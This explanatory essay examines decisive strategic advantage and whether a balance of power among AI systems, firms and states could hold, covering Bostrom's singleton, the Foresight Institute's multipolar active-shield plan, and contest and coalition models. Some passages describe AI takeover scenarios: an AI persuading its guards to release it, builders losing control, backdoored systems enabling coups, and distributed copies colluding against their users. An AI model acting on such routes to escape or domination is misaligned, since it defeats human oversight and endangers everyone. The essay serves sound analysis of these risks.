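# Decisive strategic advantage and the balance of power among AI agents

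## What is a decisive strategic advantage, and why does it matter for agents that keep each other in check?

A decisive strategic advantage is "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". This wording comes from *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), a summary written for an online reading group of a chapter in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The philosopher defined the term there while discussing whether a single artificial intelligence project could come to dictate the future. The holder could be an AI system, a company, a government or an alliance, and the advantage could in principle come from something other than AI.

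Some proposals for living with very capable AI depend on no agent having a decisive strategic advantage. An agent here is any party that pursues goals and can make or break agreements: an AI system, a firm, a state, or a group of these acting as one. In one proposal, published by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit in San Francisco, many agents of comparable strength agree on limits to what each may do to the others. These limits are called negotiated boundaries, and the agents enforce them by together stopping any agent that crosses one. If one agent had a decisive strategic advantage, the others combined could not stop it. Whether a boundary still had any force would then depend on what had made the agents respect it.

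### The singleton, and how large a lead has to be

A decisive strategic advantage might produce what Bostrom had earlier called a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and it controls the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligence (an AI that far surpasses people in every field) that nobody could threaten. It need not be uniform inside. Bostrom imagined a machine that did little except guarantee security, and that those living under it would hardly notice.

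Writers on AI call a world unipolar if it has one unchecked agent, and multipolar if it has several agents that can check one another. A town with four bakeries is multipolar, because a baker who waters down the dough loses customers to the other three. If the town had only one bakery, its customers would have nowhere else to go. A balance of power is a multipolar arrangement in which the others can stop any agent that tries to conquer them.

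The two worlds are harder to separate than their names suggest. One of Bostrom's examples of a singleton is a moral code that tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough agents have adopted the code and can monitor one another, the holdouts gain by joining, so the code could become universal. If it then coordinated behaviour across the whole world, Bostrom would count it as a singleton, although no agent had conquered another. A sufficiently extensive set of negotiated boundaries might qualify too. For questions of enforcement, the narrower case of a single agency that no rival can oppose is what matters.

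A decisive lead is one way that case could arise. Bostrom wrote that an agency with a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use its superiority to keep everyone else from catching up. He thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton, but he did not assume it would be a good one. At present, rivals can overtake or invade a state that ruins itself, its people can emigrate, and better-run neighbours offer a model for reform. A bad singleton would face none of these checks because it would have no rivals or neighbours.

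How large a lead an agent needs depends on how capable everyone else is. *Decisive strategic advantage*, Pablo's entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference pages, points out that a technology that would have allowed one agent to dominate the world in the year 1000 might no longer be enough today. For example, a regiment with machine guns might have defeated many of the armies of that time, but a modern air force would quickly destroy it. Another version of the entry, with the same title, adds that domination may be much harder than threatening destruction, since the dominant agent may have to be safe from every existing and future attack.

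Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, sets a lower bar with the term "major strategic advantage", which means an advantage sufficient to cause a catastrophe, whether or not domination follows. An AI that moved too early, killed hundreds of millions of people and failed to take control would have had a major strategic advantage but not a decisive one. The difference matters for agents that rely on mutual checks because others can still retaliate against an agent whose advantage is only major. Their threats may therefore restrain it, if it wants to avoid retaliation.

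### Being ahead, being decisively ahead, and acting on it

Discussions of AI rivalry often run three things together: having a lead, having a decisive lead, and using it.

Grace reports that in the historical technology races Bostrom examined, the front-runner was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. This interval is the lead time, the period the second-placed agent needs to reach the leader's current level. How much a lead matters depends on what it allows the leader to do, and against whom. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the 1991 Gulf War as an illustration in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The American-led coalition had about as many troops as the Iraqi army, or fewer, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 dead compared with 20,000 to 50,000 on the Iraqi side.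 Its lead was decisive against Iraq but fell far short of a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, because the same coalition could not have disarmed the Soviet Union with losses anywhere near that low.

The early atomic age is a harder case, and probably the closest historical one. Pimpale writes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, only the United States had both practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some senior officers wanted a preventive war before the Soviet Union caught up. President Eisenhower objected to the expected deaths: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." So nobody learned whether the lead was decisive. Readers commenting on Grace's summary disagreed about whether it was. One thought the United States could have bombed Soviet cities with its first few weapons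 and built more while its enemy was recovering. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and would more likely have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. If people still disagree about this decades later, a rival will not find it easy to judge an AI project's lead while it is happening.

The judgement also depends on the speed of the takeoff, which is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A slower takeoff gives people more time to respond. Bostrom argued that a faster takeoff would widen the gap between the first project and the second. Pimpale expects today's language-model methods to produce a takeoff of months to years at the quickest, during which several projects might advance together.

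An agent may also choose not to use whatever advantage it has, as Eisenhower's refusal shows. Bostrom gave reasons to expect less of this restraint from machines. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts one of them, which is that people are wary of staking everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and an artificial system may lack that caution.

Under Pimpale's definition, an agent has a decisive strategic advantage only if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing its own. A pathogen that killed 99 percent of humanity might therefore count as such an advantage for a terrorist group but not for a democracy, which would never release it. This definition is useful for ranking threats. It is less useful to agents who want to know whether a boundary will last, because an election,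 a coup or, in an AI system, a new round of training can suddenly change an agent's will without changing its capability. Bostrom's usage suits their problem better because it keeps ability and will separate.

### Who might hold it

The precautions needed against a decisive strategic advantage depend on who might gain it. Bostrom's readers usually have in mind an AI system acting for itself, but it could also be a company or state that controls an AI system, or a coalition of AI systems.

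Whether anyone holds a decisive advantage depends on who controls AI capability as well as how much of it exists. Grace notes that the copies of one AI system could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive lead, because different owners might direct them towards different ends, as has happened with most new technologies. She also distinguishes the team that builds a system from the group that controls it, which may be much larger or smaller.

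Control can also shift inside an organisation. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence turns it against the existing political and military authorities. An engineer who had inserted a backdoor might be able to do this, so a state could win the race to superintelligence and still lose power to a handful of its own citizens. Private laboratories also increasingly rival nation-states in power and reach, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, because the ability to build new models and the knowledge of their strengths and weaknesses sit mainly with the laboratories.

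Several AI systems, each too weak to overpower the rest of the world alone, could do so together if they combined their strength and kept their commitments to one another. Such a coalition can act as a single agent, so the number of AI systems is a poor measure of the number of agents. People can form such a coalition too. Pimpale gives the example of an international treaty for a joint AI project, with strong punishments for countries that defect, which would give the project's collective leadership a decisive advantage without any fighting.

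What kind of actor holds the advantage also affects how much warning the others get. A state can display a new weapon and get what it wants by threatening to use it. In Pimpale's example, a laboratory with a hidden drone swarm loses its advantage as soon as the government finds out, so the swarm is useful only if the laboratory keeps it secret and then uses it.

### What keeps a boundary in place

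Boundaries between powerful agents depend to varying degrees on physical barriers, the prospect of punishment, and the other side's own preferences. Similarly, a neighbour may stay out of a vegetable garden because the wall is high, because the owner would call the police, or because he has no use for the beans.

Strategists distinguish two ways to discourage an attack. Deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to succeed, as when a shop keeps its razor blades in a locked cabinet. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation, as when the shop puts up a notice that it prosecutes thieves. The cost of denial depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of defence. The balance favours a bicycle thief if £15 bolt cutters can open a £40 lock.

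A decisive strategic advantage removes the threat of punishment immediately or almost immediately. The police in the garden example matter because they are stronger than the neighbour. If an agent can overpower everyone else combined, no police force or coalition can punish it for what it does.

The qualification concerns the damage that victims can do while losing. Between nuclear powers, punishment depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a surprise attack. Pimpale lists the conditions for this: the victim's leaders must be able and willing to order retaliation, enough weapons must survive to carry it out, and the retaliation must hurt the attacker in a way that it cares about. An attacker escapes punishment if any one of these conditions fails, for instance because its strike kills the leadership or because it has missile defences and shelters. A dictator who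 does not care about his citizens also has little to fear from the destruction of their cities. If all the conditions hold, an agent might win a war and still lose several of its cities, and Pimpale would not call its advantage decisive. The case is less clear under Bostrom's wording, because an agent can achieve domination despite terrible losses.

To dominate the world, an agent must be able to break or bypass whatever stands between it and control, but some barriers might remain hard to cross and protect things that the agent does not much want. Cryptography may be one such barrier. Bostrom listed its wider use among the developments that could make centrally controlled singletons harder to form. But an agent that cannot break a cipher may be able to seize the person who holds the key. How well a barrier protects against a far stronger agent depends on the offense-defense balance in that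 field, and there is no reason to expect that balance to be the same for computer networks, pathogens and missiles.

An agent that keeps its agreements because it values keeping them can continue to do so after it becomes stronger than all the others. But while the others can still punish it, they can't tell from its behavior whether it respects boundaries out of conviction or fear. The difference shows only once the agent has nothing to fear, and by then the others can't correct the mistake if they misjudged it.

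### Where published opinion stands

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. According to the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming superiority. AI will take over AI research, so a small lead will keep growing, and the leader will use it to build weapons that easily neutralise its opponents' defences. Proponents of the extinction doctrine accept most of this but expect the builders to lose control, leaving the AI system itself with the power. Proponents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to do much of the work people do now without enabling any actor to prevail over all the others. The first two camps therefore both expect a decisive advantage but disagree about whether people or machines would hold it.

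The map should be read with some caution. Its makers work at ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and at the AI company Conjecture. They worked from public statements and did not count how many experts hold each view. Some people also fit more than one doctrine. The map uses *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, as an example of the replacement doctrine. But the longer version of the taxonomy, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), quotes the same essay under the dominance doctrine, for Amodei's hope that democracies might turn AI superiority into a "durable advantage".

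Aschenbrenner's view clearly fits the dominance doctrine. He writes that a lead of a couple of years on superintelligence would mean complete dominance, even over a nuclear-armed rival, and that a lead of only months could plausibly be enough. Politicians use looser language. President Trump told a reporter on 13 September 2026, "Whoever wins AI wins," as quoted in *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, a hostile opinion piece in Common Dreams. The slogan could refer to world domination or to ordinary commercial rivalry.

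Policy institutes tend to make more conditional claims. Segal writes that superintelligence would transform the strategic landscape and could arrive within three to five years if present trends hold, but adds that this is not a given. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report from a Washington security think tank, examines how the United States or China might gain or lose power as human-level AI emerges, which leaves room for outcomes well short of domination. Some experts expect faster progress. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported for the news site Defense One that superintelligence might come as early as 2027. An early arrival would not by itself give anyone a decisive lead, since several projects could reach superintelligence at about the same time.

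The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised some of the earliest detailed doubts in a guest contribution to Grace's 2014 summary. He wrote that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a technical edge still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. A project with a larger budget would need a smaller jump. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast rise in capability could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without such a rise, he saw little reason to think AI would differ from other technologies.

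## What does the Foresight Institute's multipolar plan assume?

The Foresight Institute's plan goes back to a 2017 paper, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann's *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*. They wanted to introduce several ways of reducing catastrophic risks without handing control of the world to anyone, and did not claim to offer one coherent strategy. They later expanded their ideas into an online book, *Gaming the Future*. In 2024, Duettmann published an updated and much simplified version under the same title, partly as background to the institute's AI grants. Together, these texts make clear most of what the plan needs in order to work, though none of them lists everything.

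### Civilization as an existing superintelligence

The plan starts from the claim that civilization is already a superintelligence. Peterson and colleagues support this with a thought experiment that Miller and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler published in 1988. Someone puts an ecosystem, a person or a whole society in a box and passes problems and rewards through a window. An ecosystem of algae and fish can turn light into chemical energy, but it mostly ignores the rewards. A person can solve a wider range of problems, and an industrial civilization with its own research laboratories can solve far more than any one person. If intelligence is the ability to solve problems set from outside, civilization is much more intelligent than its members. Machines already supply part of that intelligence.

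Civilization has no utility function, meaning no single measure of success to maximise. It is a compromise among people and institutions with different aims. The authors argue that it still tends to serve human interests because so much of it consists of voluntary exchange. If a farmer sells a field, both he and the buyer expect to gain. If the sale harms nobody else, it leaves some people better off and no one worse off, which the authors call a Pareto-preferred change. They say voluntary exchange moves the world in this direction only imperfectly, but they doubt that anyone could design a better system or persuade the world to adopt it.

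Foresight Institute's *9. WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, the book's chapter on AI, therefore favors admitting AI systems to this arrangement over building one AI to replace it. Different parties would run their own systems, which would trade, make requests of one another and pursue different goals. Each system would have to take account of the combined activity of the others. An agent that is small compared with the rest would also have a reason to support the rules, because they let it draw on everyone else's work.

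Under the plan, nobody would need to worry about what AI systems want, as long as they can get it only through voluntary cooperation. An AI that seeks ever more resources would be dangerous only if it could take them by force instead of having to buy them. People would therefore not need to settle old disputes in moral philosophy before building powerful AI, but safety would depend almost entirely on the defences.

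People benefit from trade only if they have something to offer. Peterson and colleagues expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that exceeds people in all intellectual tasks, to leave human labour with little or no economic value. People would then have to live on capital. They propose giving everyone alive on a chosen day an equal, tradeable share of the unclaimed resources of space, an idea Drexler called Inheritance Day. A trust would release most of these resources gradually. People would then own valuable property in a world of much stronger agents, so they would depend even more on the defences.

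Peterson and colleagues offer as evidence that a multipolar world could be stable the fact that civilization has largely survived the rivalry of states and large companies, which they also regard as superintelligences. But states and companies consist of people. Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that human speed limits these institutions on some tasks, and they note elsewhere that soldiers can refuse an illegitimate order, which an automated weapon will not do. An AI system that can copy itself and needs no human staff would lack these limits, so history is weaker evidence of how a group of such systems would behave.

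### How the active shield would work

Foresight Institute's *7. DEFEND AGAINST PHYSICAL THREATS* describes the main physical defence, which is meant to avoid two dangers. The first is that cheap biotechnology, robotics and, later, atomically precise manufacturing could allow a few people to kill a great many. The second is that a world government strong enough to prevent this would attract people who wanted to capture it, and if it destroyed itself, no independent power would remain to take its place.

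The plan would counter both dangers with a multipolar active shield, a network of automated defences that detects and responds to attacks without any single party in control. Drexler proposed active shields in 1986 to protect against nanotechnology weapons.

The first step is to monitor dangerous technologies with sensors that encrypt what they record. Software would search the encrypted data for warning signs that the parties had agreed on, and people would see nothing unless it found one. A bomb-sniffing dog offers similar privacy, since it reacts to explosives and reveals nothing else about what is in a bag. The monitoring would still have to go much further than it does for nuclear weapons. Nuclear tests are easy to detect, and ordinary people have no private reason to do anything that resembles one, but a pathogen can come from a small laboratory with general-purpose equipment.

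The authors cite an early attempt at restrained surveillance. William Binney, then a senior official at the US National Security Agency, started a system called ThinThread that kept personal data encrypted unless a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it and eventually adopted a similar system without these protections. The authors accept that their own plan carries the same risk, since any power able to deploy a restrained monitoring system could also deploy an unrestrained one.

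The next step is to decide which activities count as dangerous. Under the plan, this would happen in the open, with many experts reviewing the rules and the code. If the sensors detected a forbidden activity, robots would intervene to stop it.

Finally, the sections of the shield would have to watch one another. Suppose that 20 countries each run one section. If the drones in one section attack a neighbour, the other 19 should detect this and combine their forces to disable them. The authors call such a system "mutually suspicious", because it does not depend on any one section being honest. They find it harder to see how the sections could police the misuse of information, because a section that secretly passes on private data looks the same from outside as one that protects it.

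Peterson and colleagues write that the complete system would hold an effective monopoly of force. It might therefore count as a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, though one without a ruler. They admit to a "great fear" that an active shield would be a permanent military takeover. They still favour trying, because they expect automated surveillance and enforcement to arrive in some form and would prefer a form with internal checks.

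### Security against a more intelligent attacker

Anyone who took over the shield's computers would control its weapons. Peterson and colleagues therefore treat secure computing as a precondition for the rest of the plan. They favour capability-based security, an approach from the 1960s in which each program can access only what it needs for its task. A program that displays photographs, for example, could not open a file of passwords.

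Their best example of secure software is seL4, a small operating system core that controls what other programs can do. It has a formal proof of security, and by 2017 it had withstood a simulated attack that, according to the authors, no other software had survived. Such a proof covers every attack possible under its stated assumptions, so a more intelligent attacker gains no advantage unless one of those assumptions is false. The authors therefore argue that formally secure systems built before AGI should remain formally secure after it.

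Peterson and colleagues also discuss several ways the conditions could be false. The proof depends on the hardware working as described, but a manufacturer might have built in a hidden trap door. They suggest guarding against this with reprogrammable chips that have a randomly arranged layout, which would make it very difficult to sabotage most of them in advance. These chips would reduce performance at least tenfold, and they report that even a 3 percent loss usually prevents a security measure from being widely adopted. An AI might also persuade the people guarding it to let it out. Peterson and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they doubt that people are so gullible and suggest testing it by experiment.

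A secure foundation does not protect a badly written program running on it. The DAO, for example, was an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. The ledger worked as intended, but hackers took about $60 million from the fund through a known bug in its own code. A proof about software also does not protect a sensor from deception or a robot from an explosion. The claim that security can be independent of the attacker's intelligence is therefore much stronger for the core of a computer than for the shield as a whole.

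Adoption may be the greatest practical obstacle. The world has spent trillions of dollars on software with insecure foundations, and the authors expect that even a major attack would only lead to more spending on familiar methods that don't work. They hope that secure systems can grow alongside the old ones and gradually displace them, as personal computers displaced mainframes. A fast takeoff may not leave enough time for this.

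### Five assumptions

The plan can stop one agent from overpowering the others only if the following are true:

1. Each agent is small beside the rest. The others must have far more combined strength than any agent that breaks the rules. If one company or AI system holds a large share of the world's military and computing power, this is no longer the case.

2. Defences do not weaken as attackers get smarter. The authors have an argument for this in the case of formally verified software. They offer nothing comparable for sensors, robots or people.

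3. The others can unite in time. They have to notice the attack, agree about who is responsible and bring enough force to bear before the attacker disables them. Automation would help with speed, but the parties must have agreed on the rules and built compatible systems beforehand.

4. Deployment is simultaneous. If one party can switch on its part of the shield much earlier than the rest, it will for a time have defences and weapons that nobody else has.

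5. Cooperation pays better than conquest. Agents that would gain more by overthrowing the arrangement will look for a chance to do so.

The authors concede a limit to the first of these in their chapter on AI. If one entity grew until the rest of the world was not much bigger than it, they write, it could destroy the "Schelling Point of voluntarism". A Schelling point is an option that people settle on because each expects the others to choose it. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station may both go to the main clock without having arranged it. Similarly, agents may leave one another's property alone because each expects the others to do the same and to resist anyone who doesn't.

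This expectation is weaker when one agent is much stronger than the others. If there are 100 equally strong agents, ten of them can oppose a single rule-breaker with ten times its strength, even if the other 89 do nothing. If one agent has 45 percent of the world's total strength, the others need more than four-fifths of their combined 55 percent just to match it, so a few defections would be enough to defeat them. Each might then try to make a private deal with the strongest agent before the others did, and the expectation of joint resistance would collapse.

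The fifth assumption appears most clearly in the book's last chapter, Foresight Institute's *10. ITERATE THE GAME*. Future agents, the authors write there, must expect more from using the arrangements than from taking a chance at overthrowing them. If C is the value of continued cooperation, W the value of a successful conquest, L the value of a failed one and p the chance of success, an agent keeps the rules as long as

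C > pW + (1 − p)L.

Suppose that cooperation is worth 60 to an agent, conquest 100 and a failed attempt at conquest 0. The agent will cooperate if its chance of success is below 60 percent. If the others can punish failure so severely that a failed attempt is worth −50, the threshold rises to about 73 percent. But an agent with a decisive strategic advantage is almost certain to succeed, so the punishment hardly matters, and it will cooperate only if it values cooperation more than victory. The hope behind the plan is that it would, since even an agent that excels at everything might gain from trading with specialists.

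These assumptions also depend on one another. An agent that can defeat the shield's sensors gives the others less time to unite, which raises its chance of conquest. An agent that deploys first may use its temporary advantage to become much larger than the rest. One failure could therefore cause the other protections to fail, although the shield is designed so that no single part is essential.

### The design-ahead window

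The plan assumes that engineers will be able to simulate advanced nanotechnology devices well before anyone can build them. Drexler called the period in between the design-ahead window. During this time, people could work out what the new weapons would do, design the shield in public, test it in simulation and agree to deploy it together.

But the same work would show everyone what the first side to build the technology could do with it. Suppose two countries have finished their designs. Each would prefer a joint deployment to a war, but each knows that the other could secretly build its shield first and use it to disarm its rival. Attacking early may then look safer than waiting, a situation called first-strike instability. The temptation grows because each side knows the other is making the same calculation. Peterson and colleagues write, "We see no simple answer to this challenge", and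 the book repeats the admission. It considers it unlikely that anyone will use the window successfully for safety.

Open designs and a public commitment to deploy together might reduce the suspicion but would not remove it, because each side would still need to know that the other had not started building in secret. The shield's monitoring system could provide this knowledge, but it would not be running yet. Both sides would have to rely on older and weaker inspection methods when secret construction mattered most.

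AI might leave rivals much less time to prepare a joint response. Peterson and colleagues describe the gap between design and construction for physical devices, whose makers would still need new manufacturing equipment after finishing the design. A completed AI system can run on existing computers, so rivals might have little time between learning that a powerful system is possible and facing one already in use.

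In the chapter on AI, Foresight Institute warns that nuclear-armed states might launch a first strike against a rival they believed was about to take over the world, even if the rival's technology didn't work. It concludes that the world must prevent a takeover by a single AI from ever becoming plausible. This would solve the problem if it were possible, but agents may not be able to control what their rivals consider plausible.

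Simultaneous deployment is harder still because the plan starts from a world in which the United States dominates militarily and China is rising. The authors accept that both countries would have to give up considerable military power to reach a balanced multipolar order. They suggest mutual defence pacts between separately deployed shields, modelled on the NATO nuclear-sharing arrangements that involve Germany, Italy and Turkey. They also hope international trade will create interest groups opposed to military dominance, as when British merchants who were losing trade urged peace with the American colonies. These measures might make war less attractive, but the authors do not explain why the leading power would give up an advantage it already had.

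The authors don't claim that a balance would last forever either. Their example is the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, after which dozens of military powers kept a balance for centuries until it collapsed. They hope to maintain a balance long enough for more intelligent successors to find better ways of preserving it.

### Could the first builder share the breakthrough?

Most of the plan suits a slow takeoff, which would leave time to secure computers and negotiate. Peterson and colleagues agree with Bostrom that a slow takeoff would be safer, but also that a fast one is more likely. Their reply to the fast case matters a great deal because it covers the future they expected when they wrote the paper.

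Bostrom's remedy is to give the first system the right goals, which assumes that its builders can decide what it will do. Peterson and colleagues argue that builders with that much control should also be able to prevent the system from taking over the world. They could then distribute the breakthrough so that many parties deploy many systems at the same time, for different purposes and with none able to dominate.

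The argument works fairly well for a builder that is in control and does not want to rule. Limiting a system to particular tasks may also be easier than giving it a complete and correct account of what people want. Drexler has proposed applying superintelligent problem-solving to specific fields and not creating a single general agent until researchers have solved the safety problem. If this is technically possible, a cautious builder could share powerful tools without deciding what is best for humanity.

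Sharing a breakthrough would still have to produce agents that are separate and comparably strong. A company might release a copy of its system but keep a better version or most of the computing power for itself, or leave a back door in every copy. If some recipients wanted to cause mass death, the others would need working defences almost immediately. Sharing would therefore require much of the preparation that a fast takeoff might not leave time for.

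The argument fails for a builder that wants to dominate, because it would choose not to share the system even if it could. Peterson and colleagues show that anyone with enough control can distribute the system, and they recommend doing so, but neither point gives such a builder a reason to comply. Other agents could force it to share only if they were still strong enough, or if they had secured control over its computers or staff before the breakthrough. Either way, a balance of power would already have to exist, which is what distribution was supposed to create.

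The argument also doesn't help if the builder has lost control, because it assumes that people can determine what the first system does. Bostrom's plan would fail for the same reason, so it is still true that anyone who can carry out his plan can probably carry out Foresight's as well. But this is a claim about which plan a capable and well-meaning builder should prefer, and it does not show that such a builder will be the first to succeed.

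The builder might also believe that a system is safe but have overlooked a fault. Distributing copies would then spread the fault to every recipient. If it made the copies pursue a common goal against their users, hundreds of apparently independent AI agents might in practice act as a single agent. Systems that different teams had developed separately would be less likely to fail in the same way, but in a fast takeoff the other teams would not yet have finished theirs.

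## When does a balance of power hold, and when does it break?

Economists and political scientists study balances of power mostly with small mathematical models. In the simplest, each agent has some amount of strength and the stronger side wins every fight. If three agents hold 40, 35 and 25 percent of the total, any two are together stronger than the third and can stop it if it attacks. If the agents hold 55, 25 and 20 percent, the two weaker ones have only 45 percent between them and cannot stop the strongest.

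### Counting coalitions

Even if no agent has a majority, some may be in danger, because agents can combine to rob another as well as to defend it. With holdings of 40, 35 and 25, for example, the first two agents could combine to rob the third.

A working paper by the economist Konstantin Sonin and colleagues describes a reason for them to hesitate. In its model, a group with more guns can eliminate a group with fewer, but part of the winning group can then turn on the rest. Suppose the agents with 40 and 35 eliminate the one with 25. The agent with 40 can then eliminate the agent with 35, so the agent with 35 will refuse to take part if it thinks ahead. The same holds for every other pair, because the weaker partner would always be eliminated next. Three equally strong agents are less safe, because two of them can eliminate the third and then coexist, since neither can overpower the other.

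The unequal agents lose this protection if they can divide the loot exactly. The first could take 10 from the third and the second could take 15, leaving both with 50. The third agent might prevent this by giving the first 10 in advance, which would make the holdings 50, 35 and 15. The first could not then beat the other two together, and the second would be foolish to help it grow further, so the third would survive.

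Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (1989) name this difference in *The Balance of Power*. An international system has system stability if no state risks losing its sovereignty, and resource stability if the distribution of wealth and power can change only because some economies do better than others. *Balance of Power and System Stability*, a later article on simulating such systems, says that under system stability each state can guarantee its existence, and under resource stability it can also guarantee its present resources. The agent that gave up 10 units for its safety had only the first guarantee. A negotiated boundary around property needs the second, because otherwise stronger agents could keep demanding resources from the owner as long as they left it alive.

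A small agent may also go undefended because no one needs its help. If four agents hold shares of 30, 30, 30 and 10 percent, any two of the larger ones have a majority, and adding the smallest never turns a losing coalition into a winning one. If agents defend only those whose help they might need later, nobody will defend the smallest. It is safe only if the others oppose every attack, whoever the victim is. Under the Foresight Institute's plan, people may end up living on their capital among much stronger AI agents, which would put them in the position of the smallest agent.

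Resource stability also permits growth. An agent can grow from 40 to 55 by being more productive than the others, without attacking anyone or breaking any agreement. Niou and colleagues therefore include growth in their theory, along with preventive war, in which a state attacks a rival before the rival becomes too strong.

### How much is an advantage worth in a fight?

Coalition arithmetic treats 51 against 49 as a certain victory, but the larger force sometimes loses. Economists describe this with a contest success function, which gives each side's probability of winning as a function of its effort. Elections and lobbying have the same structure, as Levine and Mattozzi point out in *Success in contests*. A common version gives agent 1 the probability

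F₁ᵐ / (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ),

where F₁ and F₂ are the two sides' fighting efforts and m is the decisiveness parameter. *The theory of contests*, a survey of this literature, begins with the case m = 1, in which an agent's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. A higher m makes the same advantage count for more:

| Forces | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 55% | 60% | 69% |
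| 3 to 1 | 75% | 90% | 99% |
| 10 to 1 | 91% | 99% | 99.99% |

If the larger side always won, an agent with 55 percent of the world's strength could conquer everyone else. At m = 1, its chance of winning would be only slightly better than even. The share of strength an agent needs for a decisive strategic advantage therefore depends on m, and it may be well above half.

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) asked when agents can coexist under anarchy, meaning with no government above them. His examples, in a book chapter of the same name (Hirshleifer, online edition 2009), include gangs in Prohibition-era Chicago, miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and male elephant seals. "Anarchy is not chaos," he wrote, since such relationships can form a stable system. In his model, each side divides its resources between production and fighting. Anarchy lasts only if decisiveness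 is low enough that extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns, and if every side's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive.

A simplified example shows how high decisiveness, m, can destroy a balance. Two agents repeatedly fight over everything they own. Each receives a share equal to its chance of winning, and that share becomes its force in the next round. At m = 1, a division of 55 to 45 never changes. At m = 2, the stronger agent's share rises from 55 to 60, 69, 83 and then 96 percent in four rounds. At m = ½, the gap closes, and the stronger agent's share falls to 52.5 and then about 51 percent. In this example, m determines whether a lead grows, persists or shrinks, regardless of the lead's size.

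The income condition can fail even if the agents are evenly matched. Suppose each has 100 units, spends F of them on fighting and produces with the rest, and they then contest everything they have both produced. One more unit of fighting raises an agent's share by m/4F. Total production is 2(100 − F), so the extra unit brings in m(100 − F)/2F. It also costs the agent half a unit, because it would have kept half of what that unit could have produced. Gain and cost are equal when

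F = 100m / (1 + m).

At m = 1, each agent spends 50 on fighting and has an income of 50. At m = 4, each spends 80 and has an income of 20. If an agent needs an income of 25 to survive, neither can survive at m = 4, even though they are evenly matched.

Hirshleifer treats each side as a single decision-maker. *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) notes that the system in his model breaks down abruptly once decisiveness passes some value above one. When Hausken included the collective action problem inside each group, where members would rather leave the fighting to others, the mixture of fighting and production remained stable even at high decisiveness, though it became gradually easier to upset. This is reassuring about nations and companies, which consist of people who avoid risk and effort. It is less reassuring about an AI system whose copies all work for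 the same goal, because the assumption of a single decision-maker may fit such a system better than it fits any human group.

The formula also depends only on the ratio of the forces, so 3 against 1 gives the same odds as 300 against 100. In a 1989 note, Hirshleifer pointed out that earlier work had ignored a second family of functions, in which success depends on the difference between the forces. A lead of 200 units then counts for far more than a lead of 2. If two unequal agents grew at the same percentage rate, the stronger one's odds of winning would rise under such a function, even though the ratio between them stayed the same. Nobody knows which family would better describe a conflict between advanced AI systems.

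### What does property amount to if the strong can take it?

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) went further than Hirshleifer by removing all uncertainty from fighting. Its agents have a fixed order of strength that everyone knows, and a stronger agent can take whatever it likes from a weaker one without any loss to itself. The jungle is in equilibrium when no agent wants anything that a weaker agent holds or that nobody holds.

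An equilibrium results when the strongest agent chooses its favourite bundle of goods, the second strongest chooses from what is left, and so on. For example, suppose three agents want computer servers and there are 100 in total. The strongest can use at most 60, the second 30 and the third 20, so they end up with 60, 30 and 10.

Piccione and Rubinstein prove that under standard assumptions such an equilibrium exists and is efficient, meaning nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off. But efficiency does not protect the third agent in the server example. The second agent could take the third agent's ten servers at any time, and leaves them alone only because it cannot use them.

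The result therefore depends heavily on the limit to what each agent can use. Piccione and Rubinstein write that without one, the strongest agent would get everything. They defend the limit for ordinary consumption, which has physical bounds, but agree that it would be implausible for the desire for wealth. An AI system that can run more copies of itself on more servers may have no such limit. They add that the limit could also stand for how much an agent can guard. Weaker agents would then keep whatever the stronger ones could not protect, although the outcome might no longer be efficient.

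It may be hard to tell from the outside whether agents live in a market or a jungle. In one of the paper's examples, a chief owns all the houses and wants only gold, while several merchants own gold and each want one house. The richest merchant gets his first choice in a market, and the strongest merchant gets his in a jungle where the chief is weakest. If the richest merchants are also the strongest, both systems give every merchant the same house. A jungle can also lack visible fighting, since Rubinstein remarks that if everyone knows who is stronger, a weaker agent can be persuaded to hand over its goods without resistance. A long period of peaceful transfers is therefore poor evidence that boundaries protect anyone.

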